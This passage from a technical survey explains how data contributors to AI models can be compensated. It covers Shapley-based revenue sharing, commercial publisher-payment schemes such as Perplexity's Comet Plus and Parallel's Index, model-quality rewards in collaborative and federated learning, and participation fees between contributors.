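If the second subscriber makes 180 queries instead of 90, A's payment under pooled accounting drops from 2 to about 1.05, even though subscribers use A's data as much as before. Under per-subscriber accounting, A still gets 10. But A and B can still reduce each other's payments under this method if they serve the same subscriber. For example, if A's subscriber makes another 10 queries that use B's data, A's payment falls to 5.

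Music streaming services face the same choice. Under a pro-rata rule, an artist's income depends on their share of all streams, while a user-centric rule divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber plays. Critics often complain that pro-rata division makes light users pay for heavy users' favourites. However, *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar et al., 2026) cites work by Alaei, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Pekec that identifies conditions under which the pro-rata rule leaves some parties better off and nobody worse off.

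Income that arises query by query behaves differently. For a query $q$ that earns $r_q$, from an advertisement for example, Ye and Yoganarasimhan pay document $i$

$$\frac{\phi_i(q)}{V_q}\,\beta\,r_q,$$

where $V_q$ is the total score of the documents that the model retrieved for that query. Only those documents share the money. For subscriptions, they average each document's scores over all queries and divide the month's revenue in proportion, so every document used that month competes with every other.

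If each of the 100 queries in the example earned 0.20, A would again receive 2. Another 90 queries to B's data would bring in another 18, and A would still receive 2. So the dilution under pooled accounting comes from the flat fee, which does not grow with the number of queries.

### Scoring a single output

A royalty on a generated image requires some measure of what each contributor's data did for that image. Wang and colleagues use the probability that a model would generate it. For an output $x$, the value of coalition $C$ is

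$$v(C)=\log_2\frac{p_C(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)},$$

where $p_C(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under a model trained with the coalition's data, and $p_\emptyset(x)$ is its probability under a model trained only on public-domain data. Suppose one painter's works make an image 4 times as likely, another's make it twice as likely, and both together make it 16 times as likely. The coalition values are then 2, 1 and 4, the Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5, and the painters get 62.5% and 37.5% of the royalty.

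In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on a large art collection that excluded Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. The largest share went to the painter whose style the image resembled, and when a prompt mixed styles, each painter involved received a share. They obtained similar results with the logos of four brands. In a test on medical abstracts with a small language model, other medical abstracts scored highest, Wikipedia had a small positive score, and a collection of European Parliament text, much of it in foreign languages, had a negative score.

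These tests show that the scores identify relevant sources, but not that the payments are right. The probability of an image is only a proxy for the unknown price that customers would pay for a model trained on half the data, and doubling the probability need not double that price. The formula also pays out the whole contributors' pool even when no contributor's data is relevant. When Wang and colleagues generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, neither of which was among the four brands, the shares came out nearly equal. They consider this result sensible because it favours nobody, but it means that Starbucks and Vodafone would collect royalties on a DHL logo. An operator could avoid this by lowering $\beta$ when the total score is close to zero.

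Ye and Yoganarasimhan score answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. They wrote two questions about each of 24 Amazon products. For each question, the system retrieved eight reviews, and GPT-4o summarised them and rated how much relevant information the summary covered. They repeated this for every combination of the eight reviews to calculate each review's exact Shapley value. For a question about the quality of a wireless controller, a review that compared it with other versions scored 1.83, while one that was mostly about shipping and gifts scored 0.17.

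Measured against these values, an equal split was wrong by more than 150% on average, and a split by each review's relevance to the question by more than 30%. The average for equal splits overstates the typical error because one low-value review can dominate it. The eight controller reviews add up to 9.00, so an equal split gives each 1.125. That is about 39% too little for the best review and more than 500% too much for the worst, which accounts for most of the average error on that question. The comparison uses the Shapley value as the definition of fairness, so it cannot be evidence that the Shapley value is fair.

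Ma and colleagues avoid counterfactuals altogether. In their market, a gating network (a small model that decides how much weight each expert model gets for each input) already records how much the service relies on each expert. An expert's score is its average weight, discounted for its running cost:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_i\,e^{-\lambda c_i}\bigr].$$

With $\lambda=0.6$, two experts with equal weights and costs of 0.5 and 1.5 receive about 65% and 35% of the pool. The broker has already subtracted running costs from the price, so the discount is an extra penalty on expensive experts. Since the weights add up to one, an expert can gain weight only if others lose it.

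With four experts, this calculation was about 100 times faster than computing exact Shapley values on one data set and 82 times faster on another. Across 15 data sets, the gating method also achieved the highest average score for prediction quality minus running cost, which is the quantity it was trained to maximise. The experiments did not examine how owners would respond to the payments. If a heavily used expert is easy to replace, its weight also overstates what the service would lose without it.

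### Estimating the split and repeating it

Computing exact scores for every transaction would cost too much. Eight documents form 255 non-empty combinations, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan needed one summary and four ratings for each, which cost about $1.30 per question. They calculate that a search engine with 400 million monthly queries would spend over $520 million a month. Their method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents with similar content, values the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members. Sorting the eight documents into five groups reduces the number of combinations to 31.

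The operator can also value a random sample of transactions. Valuing 10,000 questions at $1.30 each would cost $13,000. The estimates would be accurate for documents that the model uses often. A document that helps with one question in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample, so its owner would usually receive nothing and occasionally receive far too much.

Sampling can also introduce a systematic error. Wang and colleagues propose estimating a contributor's average share from the sample and multiplying it by the day's income, which works if shares are unrelated to prices. Suppose half the transactions cost 1 and use only B's data, while the other half cost 9 and use only A's. A's average share is 50%, but its data earned 90% of the income. Weighting each sampled transaction by its price removes this error.

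Contributors' shares can change even when nothing about the contributors has changed. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) considers hospitals that each supply a fresh random batch of 500 patient records whenever a buyer requests data. Each batch trains a slightly different model, so the Shapley values differ too. In a small numerical example, three contributors score 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 in one round and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 in the next. The third contributor's share of the pool falls from 50% to 31%, and the second's nearly doubles. Part of this change comes from estimating each round's scores with only two of the orders in which the contributors could join. If rounds are independent, averaging four of them halves the typical random error. Paying on a running average would give contributors steadier incomes, but it would be slower to reward a real improvement.

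### A fixed budget and contributors who can leave

Under any of these rules, a contributor may find that its payment does not cover its costs. Anagnostides and colleagues study an operator with a fixed budget $P$ and contributors who each decide whether to take part, at a cost that only they know. If $S$ is the set of those who take part, the usual Shapley rule pays $P\,\phi_i/v(S)$, with the scores calculated within $S$. They compare it with a rule based on leave-one-out values:

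$$p_i=P\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

They assume diminishing returns, which rules out complementary data.

Under the Shapley rule, participation may never settle down. In one example with four contributors, the third always wants to take part. If the first and third are participating, the second joins and reduces the first's payment below its cost, so the first leaves. The fourth then joins, the second leaves, the first returns, and the fourth leaves. Only the first and third remain, so the cycle can restart. However, a contributor gains less than 1% of the budget from each move, so a modest cost of joining or leaving would stop the cycle. The example does not show that such instability is common.

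The leave-one-out rule always has a stable outcome as long as each contributor's cost is below the budget. A newcomer with cost $c_i$ profits from joining exactly when

$$\Bigl(1-\frac{c_i}{P}\Bigr)\,v(S\cup\{i\})>v(S).$$

When the current group has positive value, every profitable decision to join or leave raises the product of the group's value and the factors $(1-c_i/P)$ for all its members. There are only finitely many possible groups, so the joining and leaving must eventually stop.

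Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that if no contributor's cost exceeds 10% of the budget, the group that forms in the stable outcome is worth at least 47% of the best group that an operator who knew all the costs could afford. This guarantee approaches one half as individual costs shrink relative to the budget, and no fixed rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half. The Shapley rule approaches the same guarantee on average when contributors adjust by trial and error, so its weakness is more a lack of stability than the value of the data it attracts.

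The leave-one-out rule can be harsh on contributors. The two hospitals would receive 3/8 and 1/8 of the budget, and the operator would keep the other half. With complementary data, the rule can instead require payments that exceed the budget. If the model is worthless unless both hospitals contribute, the rule entitles each of them to the entire budget, and the operator cannot pay both.

### Schemes that AI companies run

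The commercial schemes with published terms mostly pay publishers. Perplexity opened Comet Plus with a pool of $42.5 million. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has cooked up a new way to pay publishers*, the pool will grow over time, and the 20% that Perplexity keeps will go to "compute". Search Engine Journal reported that Perplexity bases payment on three kinds of use: human visits, search citations and agent actions, in which Perplexity's assistant uses an article to carry out a task. If Perplexity divides the pool by each publisher's share of this traffic, a publisher's income will fall whenever the others' traffic grows faster than the pool.

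Index, which the start-up Parallel launched in May 2026 to pay sites whose content AI agents use, comes closest to the academic proposals. Parallel, which sells web search tools for these agents, calculates payments by estimating each source's Shapley value in the work that an agent performs, so content that is hard to replace, or that agents use in valuable work, earns more (Parallel, 2026). Site owners can see which queries their pages answer and how unique their contribution is. But to check its Shapley value, a publisher would also need to know what the agent would have produced without its pages, which only the operator can easily find out. Fortune (2026), a paid participant, reports that publishers may worry about depending on yet another intermediary.

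ProRata also pays according to measured contribution, but Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that its scoring method is proprietary. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, has a product, Pay Per Crawl, that lets a publisher charge AI companies a flat price for each request to its site, without measuring contribution.

| Scheme | Basis of payment | Can other contributors reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
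| Perplexity's Comet Plus | Share of a subscription pool, by use | Yes, if their use grows faster than the pool |
| Parallel's Index | Estimated Shapley value in agents' work | Yes, by supplying similar content |
| ProRata | Half of revenue, by a proprietary score | Probably, since sources share the same half |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Flat price per request | Only by attracting requests away |
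| OpenAI's news licences | Negotiated fixed fee | Not during the contract |

Google's pilot is harder to classify. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that small and midsize sites earn the equivalent of less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue from the pilot, while one early participant earns over $1 million a year. The gap could reflect real differences in contribution, differences in traffic, or better terms for those who joined first. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) finds that the big companies' programmes differ in how they pay site owners and what they report to them.

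Licensing fees differ from revenue shares. OpenAI has licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, and Fortune describes such deals as fixed-fee. Once a publisher has signed, its income does not depend on how many others sign or how good their material is. Other publishers can affect the fee only during the negotiation, when a buyer that already has similar articles may offer less. In Ma and colleagues' market, the broker likewise pays each data provider a quoted price and shares revenue only among the model owners.

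The security of a licence is mostly available to large publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the largest groups sign most of the direct deals, which can bring in as much as $50 million a year, while the lowest prices are a tenth of a cent per page. At that price, a publisher would have to sell 50 billion page reads a year to earn as much. However, a publisher paid a fixed fee gets no share of the growth if the model sells far better than either side expected.

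## Paying contributors with models of different quality

An operator can spend a revenue pool only once, but copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so both hospitals can have the full model worth 8. Sim and colleagues, whose 2020 paper sets out the main scheme for rewarding contributors with models, also give practical reasons for not using money. Hospitals mainly want better predictions, a collaboration may have no revenue to share, and a contributor with valuable data may have no money to pay others. But if everyone gets the best model regardless of what they contribute, they have little reason to contribute more. The mediator in the 2020 scheme therefore trains a separate model for each contributor and gives better ones to those who contributed more.

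### What the models have to satisfy

Let $r_i$ be the value of the model that contributor $i$ receives, measured on the same scale as the coalition values. $r_i$ cannot be negative. The table lists the other conditions and applies them to the two hospitals, whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together.

| Condition | Requirement | For the two hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | No model is worth more than $v(N)$ | Neither model exceeds 8 |
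| Weak efficiency | At least one contributor gets a model worth $v(N)$ | At least one model is worth 8 |
| Individual rationality | $r_i\ge v(\{i\})$ | At least 7 for hospital 1 and 5 for hospital 2 |
| Fairness | Better data earns a better model | Hospital 1's model is the better one |
| Stability | In every coalition $C$, some member has $r_i\ge v(C)$ | Nothing beyond the rows above |
| Group welfare | The sum of the $r_i$ is as large as possible | Both models are worth 8 |

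Group welfare, in the last row, conflicts with fairness, so Sim and colleagues pursue it only as far as the other conditions allow. Stability is also optional.

Fairness has four conditions. The first two, which carry over from the Shapley axioms, are that equal contributors get equally good models and that a contributor that adds nothing gets a worthless one. Third, if one contributor adds at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to some, it must get a better model than the other. Fourth, a contributor whose data improves must get a better model than before, if a better one is available.

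Two simple rules fail this test: giving each contributor a model worth its standalone value, and giving each a model worth its leave-one-out value. Neither reward would change if a contributor's data became more useful to some smaller group of partners. Shapley values would change, and they meet all four parts of the fairness condition. However, the hospitals' Shapley values are 5 and 3, so models worth exactly that much would be worse than the ones the hospitals could train alone. This is a general problem when data has diminishing returns, because a Shapley value then never exceeds the standalone value. Since models can be copied freely, the mediator can scale up all the rewards.

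### The rule and its exponent

Sim and colleagues scale them with the formula

$$r_i=\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho}v(N),$$

where $\phi^*$ is the largest Shapley value in the group and $\rho$ is a number from 0 to 1. The top contributor always gets the full model. For everyone else, $\rho$ sets how much a lower score costs.

| $\rho$ | Hospital 1's model | Hospital 2's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
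| 1 | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

At $\rho=1$, rewards are proportional to Shapley values and hospital 2 gets $8\times3/5=4.8$, less than the 5 it had alone. It still has its own records, so it would presumably ignore the new model and train its own. It would have shared its data for nothing. To satisfy individual rationality, the exponent must be no larger than

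$$\rho_r=\min_i\frac{\log\bigl(v(\{i\})/v(N)\bigr)}{\log(\phi_i/\phi^*)},$$

taken over the contributors below the top. Here that is $\log(5/8)/\log(3/5)\approx0.92$. Because the formula takes a minimum, one contributor with a good standalone model and a low Shapley value can force a lower exponent on the whole group.

When $\rho=0$, everyone gets the full model and group welfare is highest, but a contributor that sends no data gets as good a model as the one whose data matters most. The only reward for sending better data is a better shared model.

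Stability can require a smaller exponent $\rho$ than individual rationality does. A group that leaves would have to divide any money it earns, but every member can have a copy of a model the group trains, so a coalition has a reason to leave if its joint model is better than what each member now receives. In Sim and colleagues' synthetic experiment, two of the three contributors covered opposite halves of one input's range. The full model was worth 94.59, and at $\rho=1$ those two would get models worth about 80.0 and 84.2. Both are better than the models they could train alone, but the two could train an even better one together. The mediator can keep them from leaving by lowering $\rho$ until the better of their two rewards matches what the pair could produce.

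The contributors may have to agree on the exponent $\rho$ before they know their scores. Sim and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty is a reason to choose a small $\rho$, since any contributor might turn out to have a low score.

### Whether a stronger partner means a worse model

A relative reward falls when the others' total value rises. The rule above does not depend on that total directly. For a contributor below the top, small changes combine as follows:

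$$\%\,\text{change in }r_i\approx\rho\,(\%\,\text{change in }\phi_i-\%\,\text{change in }\phi^*)+\%\,\text{change in }v(N).$$

When the top contributor's data improves, both $\phi^*$ and $v(N)$ rise. The higher $\phi^*$ lowers $r_i$, while the higher $v(N)$ raises it. If the data sets do not overlap, each unit of value added to the top contributor's data adds one unit to both $\phi^*$ and $v(N)$. The others' models then get worse exactly when $\rho$ is larger than $\phi^*/v(N)$, the top contributor's share of the total value.

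Take again the three contributors with non-overlapping data worth 30, 20 and 10, and suppose that the top one improves from 30 to 40. The full model goes from 60 to 70. The middle contributor's model changes like this:

| $\rho$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 0.25 | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| 0 | 60 | 70 |

The top contributor starts with half of the total value, so raising the value of its data barely changes the other contributors' rewards at $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=1$, raising it always lowers their rewards if the data sets do not overlap.

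An improvement by anyone below the top has the opposite effect in this setting, because it raises $v(N)$ without changing $\phi^*$. The top contributor gains from everyone's data as long as it stays on top. Suppose $\rho=1$ and there are only two contributors, one fixed at 30 and a rival who rises from 20. The fixed contributor's model is worth 50 at first and 60 when the rival reaches 30. The model's value then falls, reaching 45 when the rival is at 60.

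Overlap also lowers $\phi_i$, but this need not reduce the leader's reward. In the earlier example, hospital 1 lost income from a fixed pool when hospital 2 collected more records. Under this rule, hospital 1's model instead improves from 8 to 8.4.

So the general assumption holds here only for some contributors and some values of $\rho$. It fits best once training is over and $v(N)$ is fixed. Any contributor other than the leader then gets a better model if its score rises relative to the leader's, but the leader has nothing more to gain if it cares only about its own model.

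### How the mediator makes a weaker model

In Sim and colleagues' method, the mediator trains contributor $i$'s model on everyone's data, but adds Gaussian noise to the recorded outcomes in the other contributors' records. With no noise, the model is worth $v(N)$. As the noise grows without limit, the other records become useless and the value falls to $v(\{i\})$. The mediator searches for the amount of noise that gives the value it has promised. It could instead train the model on part of the pooled data, but there are too many possible subsets to search, and perhaps none has exactly the right value.

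The mediator can finely control a model's quality by adding noise to its training data. Suppose the model estimates an average, and each outcome has a variance of 1. Adding noise with a variance of 2 to each outcome triples the variance, so 300 noisy records give about as precise an estimate as 100 clean ones.

Because the contributor's own records stay clean, the contributor cannot improve the model afterwards by training on them again, and the mediator cannot produce a model worth less than the contributor's own. Hospital 2 would therefore receive a model worth at least 5, even though the formula assigns it 4.8 at $\rho=1$.

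In their 2020 experiments, Sim and colleagues tested the scheme on small Bayesian regression models, mostly with three contributors. One data set was synthetic, one recorded the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, and one contained Californian house values. For the diabetes and housing tests, they partly sorted the data by a randomly chosen input, such as a patient's age, and cut it into blocks of random size, so contributors held different amounts of partly overlapping data. Contributors with higher Shapley values generally received models that predicted better, and lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5 helped those with lower values.

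But in about 15% of cases on the diabetes and housing data, a contributor's new model predicted worse than the one it could have trained alone, even though the scheme satisfied individual rationality in all of these cases. The guarantee concerns information gain, and a model can be more certain about its parameters without predicting better on a particular test set. Some of the failures may be due to chance, and some occurred where even the full model offered little or no improvement.

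In a test with ten contributors, most models at $\rho=0.5$ predicted nearly as well as the full model, perhaps because the task did not need all the data. A mediator can therefore withhold a lot of information without reducing accuracy much, so the penalty for a low score is weaker than the formula implies.

### A different score and a different reward

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep the rule and change the score. They replace each marginal contribution with the proportional gain

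$$\frac{v(C\cup\{i\})}{v(C)}-1,$$

and count it as zero when $v(C)$ is zero. Raising a model's value from 10 to 12 and raising it from 90 to 92 are equal contributions in the ordinary calculation. By ratio, they are gains of 20% and about 2%.

They prove that this score meets the same kinds of conditions, although they weaken two parts of the fairness condition slightly. The conditions therefore do not single out the Shapley value, as the four classical axioms do when a group divides a fixed sum. The difference can be large. For the two hospitals, the calculation is

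$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\Bigl(0+\tfrac85-1\Bigr)=0.3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac87-1+0\Bigr)\approx0.071.$$

At $\rho=1$, hospital 2's model would be worth about 1.9, compared with 4.8 under the ordinary score. Individual rationality now requires $\rho$ to be about 0.33 or less.

This is a problem for Filter and colleagues' argument that ratios are better for small contributors. They report that result for seven synthetic contributors, where contributor $i$ holds data worth $\sqrt i$ and a coalition is worth the square root of the sum of its members' indices. The result is hard to reconcile with their formula, which at $\rho=1$ gives the weakest contributor about 13% of the full model's value, compared with about 22% under the ordinary Shapley value. The share is probably lower because the ratio gives no credit for joining an empty coalition, which is where small contributors with redundant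 data earn much of their ordinary Shapley value.

Tay, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards*, change the reward itself. The mediator trains a generative model on the pooled data and pays each contributor in artificial records drawn from it. A finished model is tied to one task and one design, whereas a bank with synthetic records can train whatever it likes on them, including kinds of model that do not exist yet. Contributors add the synthetic records to their own data, so none can end up with less than it started with:

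$$r_i=\max\Bigl\{v(\{i\}),\ (\phi_i/\phi^*)^{\rho}\,v^*\Bigr\},$$

where $v^*$ is the largest reward on offer. With $v^*=8$ and $\rho=1$, hospital 2 would get 5 instead of 4.8. This floor can break the fairness condition. If two contributors have data worth 5 alone but one is more useful to the others, the formula may put both below the floor, and both then get 5.

### Paying for privacy with model quality

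A contributor may want to protect the people in its records as well as get a good model. In Sim, Zhang and colleagues' *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), each contributor chooses its own level of differential privacy, which guarantees that what it shares would look much the same if any one record were missing. The contributor sends the mediator only a noisy summary of its data, and more privacy requires more noise.

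The mediator values a coalition's summaries by how far they move the model's parameters from the prior. On average, stronger privacy for a contributor lowers the value of every coalition that includes it. The contributor's Shapley value therefore falls, and under the rule with $\rho$ it receives a worse model. Sim and colleagues intend this to deter excessive privacy, because a hospital that asks for far more privacy than it needs also makes the model worse for its partners.

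They also found a better way to weaken a model. Instead of adding still more noise, the mediator reduces the weight of all the data in the Bayesian calculation:

$$q_i(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,p(D_N\mid\theta)^{\kappa_i}.$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, $p(D_N\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the pooled data given the parameters, and $q_i$ is the distribution from which contributor $i$ receives its parameters. The contributor gets the full model at $\kappa_i=1$ and only the prior at $\kappa_i=0$. Setting $\kappa_i=1/2$ is roughly like halving the number of records. Reducing $\kappa_i$ always reduces the reward, whereas adding random noise can sometimes raise it, which makes the right amount of noise hard to find.

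In tests with three contributors on synthetic, housing and diabetes data, models weakened in this way predicted better than noisy models of the same nominal value, and their quality varied less. When one contributor relaxed its privacy while the other two kept theirs fixed, its Shapley value and reward both rose.

Individual rationality is a weaker guarantee here than in the 2020 scheme. The mediator never sees the exact data, so it can only promise a model better than one trained on the contributor's noisy summary. A hospital that can use its exact records internally might still get a better model by training alone.

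### Rewards during federated training

These schemes hand out models after training. In ordinary federated learning that is too late, because every contributor downloads the latest shared model in each round. *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* (Wu, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy and colleagues, 2022), which proposed adding noise to the finished model. Contributors may also drop out if they must wait until the end for a reward.

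The alternative is to vary what contributors download during training. *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) scores each contributor by how closely its update matches the combined update in direction, which requires no test set. The server then sends back the combined update with its smallest components set to zero, zeroing more of them for contributors with lower scores.

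Xu and colleagues illustrate this with five contributors who each held 600 images of handwritten digits. Three of them had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images. On average, the server removed 34.9%, 67.6% and 83.0% of the components from these three contributors' downloads, but at most 3.5% for the two with clean labels. The noisier a contributor's labels, the further its final model was from the server's. A parameter they call altruism makes the downloads more equal, much as a smaller $\rho$ does. Wrong labels are a convenient test for this score because they pull an update away from the majority. A hospital with accurate records of unusual patients might also send updates that point away from the majority, and it would look like a poor contributor.

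Contributors can receive models of almost equal quality even when a scheme scores as perfectly fair. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) measures fairness by the correlation between contributions and the test accuracy of the final models. For contributions of 1, 2 and 10, rewards of 2, 4 and 20 give a correlation of 1, while rewards of 2, 3 and 4 give about 0.91. But accuracies of 90.1%, 90.2% and 91.0% would also give a correlation of 1, although the largest contributor's model would be only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than that of the smallest, who contributed a tenth as much. *FedSAC* (2024), which gives contributors submodels of the full model, argues that existing schemes differentiate too little to be fair to the strongest contributors.

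In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) have the opposite worry, that rewards in proportion to contribution make the rich get richer and discourage those with fewer resources. They study organisations that keep collecting data and updating a model. Their method estimates each organisation's contribution and rewards it accordingly, but the rewards become equal in the long run.

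Wu and colleagues let contributors who give more combine their own update with a larger fraction of the others' updates. Their first version divided each contribution $p_i$ by the largest one in the group, as the rule with $\rho$ does with scores. They prove that this can settle into an outcome in which everyone contributes about equally little, since a small contribution earns a full reward if nobody else gives more. They therefore replace the largest contribution with a fixed ceiling:

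$$\text{fraction of others' updates}=\min\Bigl\{\Bigl(\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ceil}}}\Bigr)^{a},\,1\Bigr\}.$$

The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, serves the same purpose as $\rho$. With $a=0.5$, a contributor at 16% of the ceiling combines its own update with 40% of the others'. Contributors are now compared with the ceiling instead of the leader, so a stronger top contributor improves the updates that everyone draws on without reducing anyone's fraction. The drawback is that contributors can't earn a larger fraction by exceeding the ceiling.

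Unequal downloads can also harm the shared training. If even one contributor falls short of the ceiling, Wu and colleagues' analysis can no longer guarantee that any model reaches the optimum, including the top contributor's, because poor updates feed into the good models. To fix this, they send each contributor a common reference model at random rounds. Everyone's model then eventually approaches the best one, provided that contributions do not shrink too quickly. Until then, larger contributors are rewarded with better models at any given point.

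### The objection that weaker models waste value

At $\rho=0.5$, the mediator gives hospital 2 a model worth 6.2, although it could have provided one worth 8 without using more resources. Hospital 1 gains nothing from the 1.8 difference, because its model is worth 8 either way. In medicine, the loss would fall on patients, who would get worse predictions than necessary.

The usual defence is that the threat of a worse model brings in more data. Suppose hospital 2 can collect the extra records from the earlier example, which raise the pooled value to 8.4, at a cost equivalent to 1 unit of model value. If both hospitals get the full model regardless, hospital 2 gains only 0.4 from the records and does not collect them. At $\rho=0.5$, its model improves from 6.2 to about 7.5, so it collects them. Hospital 1 gains 0.4, but hospital 2 is left with about 6.5 after paying for the records, compared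 with 8 under equal sharing without them. The threat brings in the data but leaves the two hospitals worse off in total than equal sharing would. With many hospitals, the same records would improve many more models, so the total could be higher than under equal sharing.

Giving every contributor the same model can fail badly in larger groups. Wu and colleagues cite a result from *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that only the contributor with the lowest costs then supplies any data. Giving contributors somewhat weaker copies of a good model is then better than giving them all the same poor one.

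However, weaker models put pressure only on contributors below the top. Hospital 1 gains 1 unit by joining, whatever the value of $\rho$. If sharing its data costs more than that, no choice of $\rho$ will persuade it, unless it also cares about staying ahead of hospital 2. The contributor with the best data is often the one a collaboration most needs, and the mediator has nothing further to offer it without money. (Payments between contributors can solve this, and they let everyone keep the full model.)

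One current drug-discovery scheme gives firms models in exchange for data, but does not vary the models' quality according to what each firm contributes. In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly opened TuneLab, a platform that lets selected biotechnology firms use models trained on its research data. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access* (2025), that data cost over $1 billion to obtain, and the firms contribute training data in return for access. A third party hosts the platform. The firms run the models on their own computers and send back only model updates, according to Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*. The first partners Lilly named were Circle Pharma and insitro. The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on 'App Store' for scientists* (2026) reports that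 Lilly was still working with small biotechnology firms on AI for drug discovery in June 2026.

Eli Lilly's announcement does not mention better models for firms that contribute more, and it describes TuneLab as an "equalizer". As described, the scheme is close to $\rho=0$, but Lilly chooses who may join, and firms that join must supply some data. This avoids the waste of giving some firms weaker models, and selection may keep out firms with nothing to offer. However, a member's main reason to supply more than the minimum is to improve the models that all members receive. Lilly supplied most of the data and can accept this more easily than an ordinary top contributor because it also invests in young biotechnology firms and rents laboratories to them.

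## Participation fees and payments between contributors

The mediator can give every contributor the best model, which avoids the waste of handing out weaker ones, and use money to account for differences in their contributions. Some contributors then pay a participation fee, and in the simplest schemes that money goes directly to the others.

The two hospitals' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. If both receive the model worth 8, they have 16 units of value between them, while a hospital on its own has only its own model. The Shapley calculation for total value, models and money combined, therefore starts from 7, 5 and 16:

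$$\tfrac12(7+16-5)=9,\qquad \tfrac12(5+16-7)=7.$$

Each hospital already holds the joint model, worth 8, so hospital 2 pays hospital 1 a fee of 1. Both end up 2 units better off than they were alone. The fee is half the difference between the standalone values, $\tfrac12[v(1)-v(2)]$, and does not depend on the joint value.

If new data raises hospital 1's standalone value to 7.5 while the joint value stays at 8, perhaps because the new records duplicate some of hospital 2's, hospital 2's fee rises to 1.25. Its net reward, the value of its model minus the fee, falls from 7 to 6.75. If the new records also raise the joint value to 8.5, the fee is still 1.25, but hospital 2's better model raises its net reward to 7.25. Hospital 2 loses overall only when the joint value rises by less than half as much as hospital 1's standalone value.

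### Paying for the whole improvement

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, would charge hospital 2 twice as much. They consider contributors who keep the model to themselves, so no customer brings in money, and they assume a fixed exchange rate between model quality and cash. They keep two of the Shapley axioms, symmetry and linearity, and replace the other two. All payments must sum to zero, and a contributor whose data adds nothing must pay the full value of the model, as an outside customer would. Only one formula satisfies all four conditions:

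$$p_i=n\phi_i-v(N).$$

Zheng and colleagues use this balanced reward, in which a negative $p_i$ is a fee. If hospitals 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 5 and 3, hospital 1 receives $2\times5-8=2$ and hospital 2 pays 2.

The fee is higher because each hospital pays for the whole improvement in its model. Hospital 1's data raised the value of hospital 2's model from 5 to 8, so hospital 2 owes 3. Hospital 1 owes 1 because its own model went from 7 to 8. When the hospitals split 16, they share the total gain equally. Here, the gain from each model's improvement goes to the hospital whose data produced it, so hospital 1 gains 3 and hospital 2 gains 1.

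| Values alone and together | Fee, splitting the total | Hospital 2's net reward | Fee, Nguyen and colleagues | Hospital 2's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 and 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 7.5, 5 and 8 | 1.25 | 6.75 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 7.5, 5 and 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 | 2.5 | 6 |

With more contributors, a rule is needed for who pays whom. Nguyen and colleagues treat each contributor in turn as the payer. The payer joins first, the others join in every possible order, and the payer gives each of them the average improvement that their data makes. If three contributors have non-overlapping data worth 30, 20 and 10, the one with data worth 10 pays 30 and 20 to the other two and receives 10 from each, a net payment of 30. The one with data worth 20 pays 40 and receives 40.

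A contributor's model and payment together are worth $v(N)+p_i=n\phi_i$, so for a given number of contributors, other people's data affects the net reward only through the contributor's own Shapley value. If the largest contributor's data improves from 30 to 40, the middle contributor has to pay 10, but its model improves from 60 to 70, so it still nets 60. Under the rule with $\rho=1$, its model would have dropped from 40 to 35. Unlike the payment, the net reward is not a relative reward. Overlapping data can still lower it, but never below the value of the model the contributor could train alone, as long as extra data never makes a model worse.

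### Contributors with small budgets

A contributor that cannot afford its fee receives a weaker model, worth

$$v(i)+\lambda_i\,[v(N)-v(i)],$$

where $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1. The same factor reduces everything it owes the others. The mediator chooses the factors that give the largest total improvement in the models while keeping every net payment within budget. Nguyen and colleagues prove that someone always gets the full model, and that a contributor who cannot afford it spends its entire budget.

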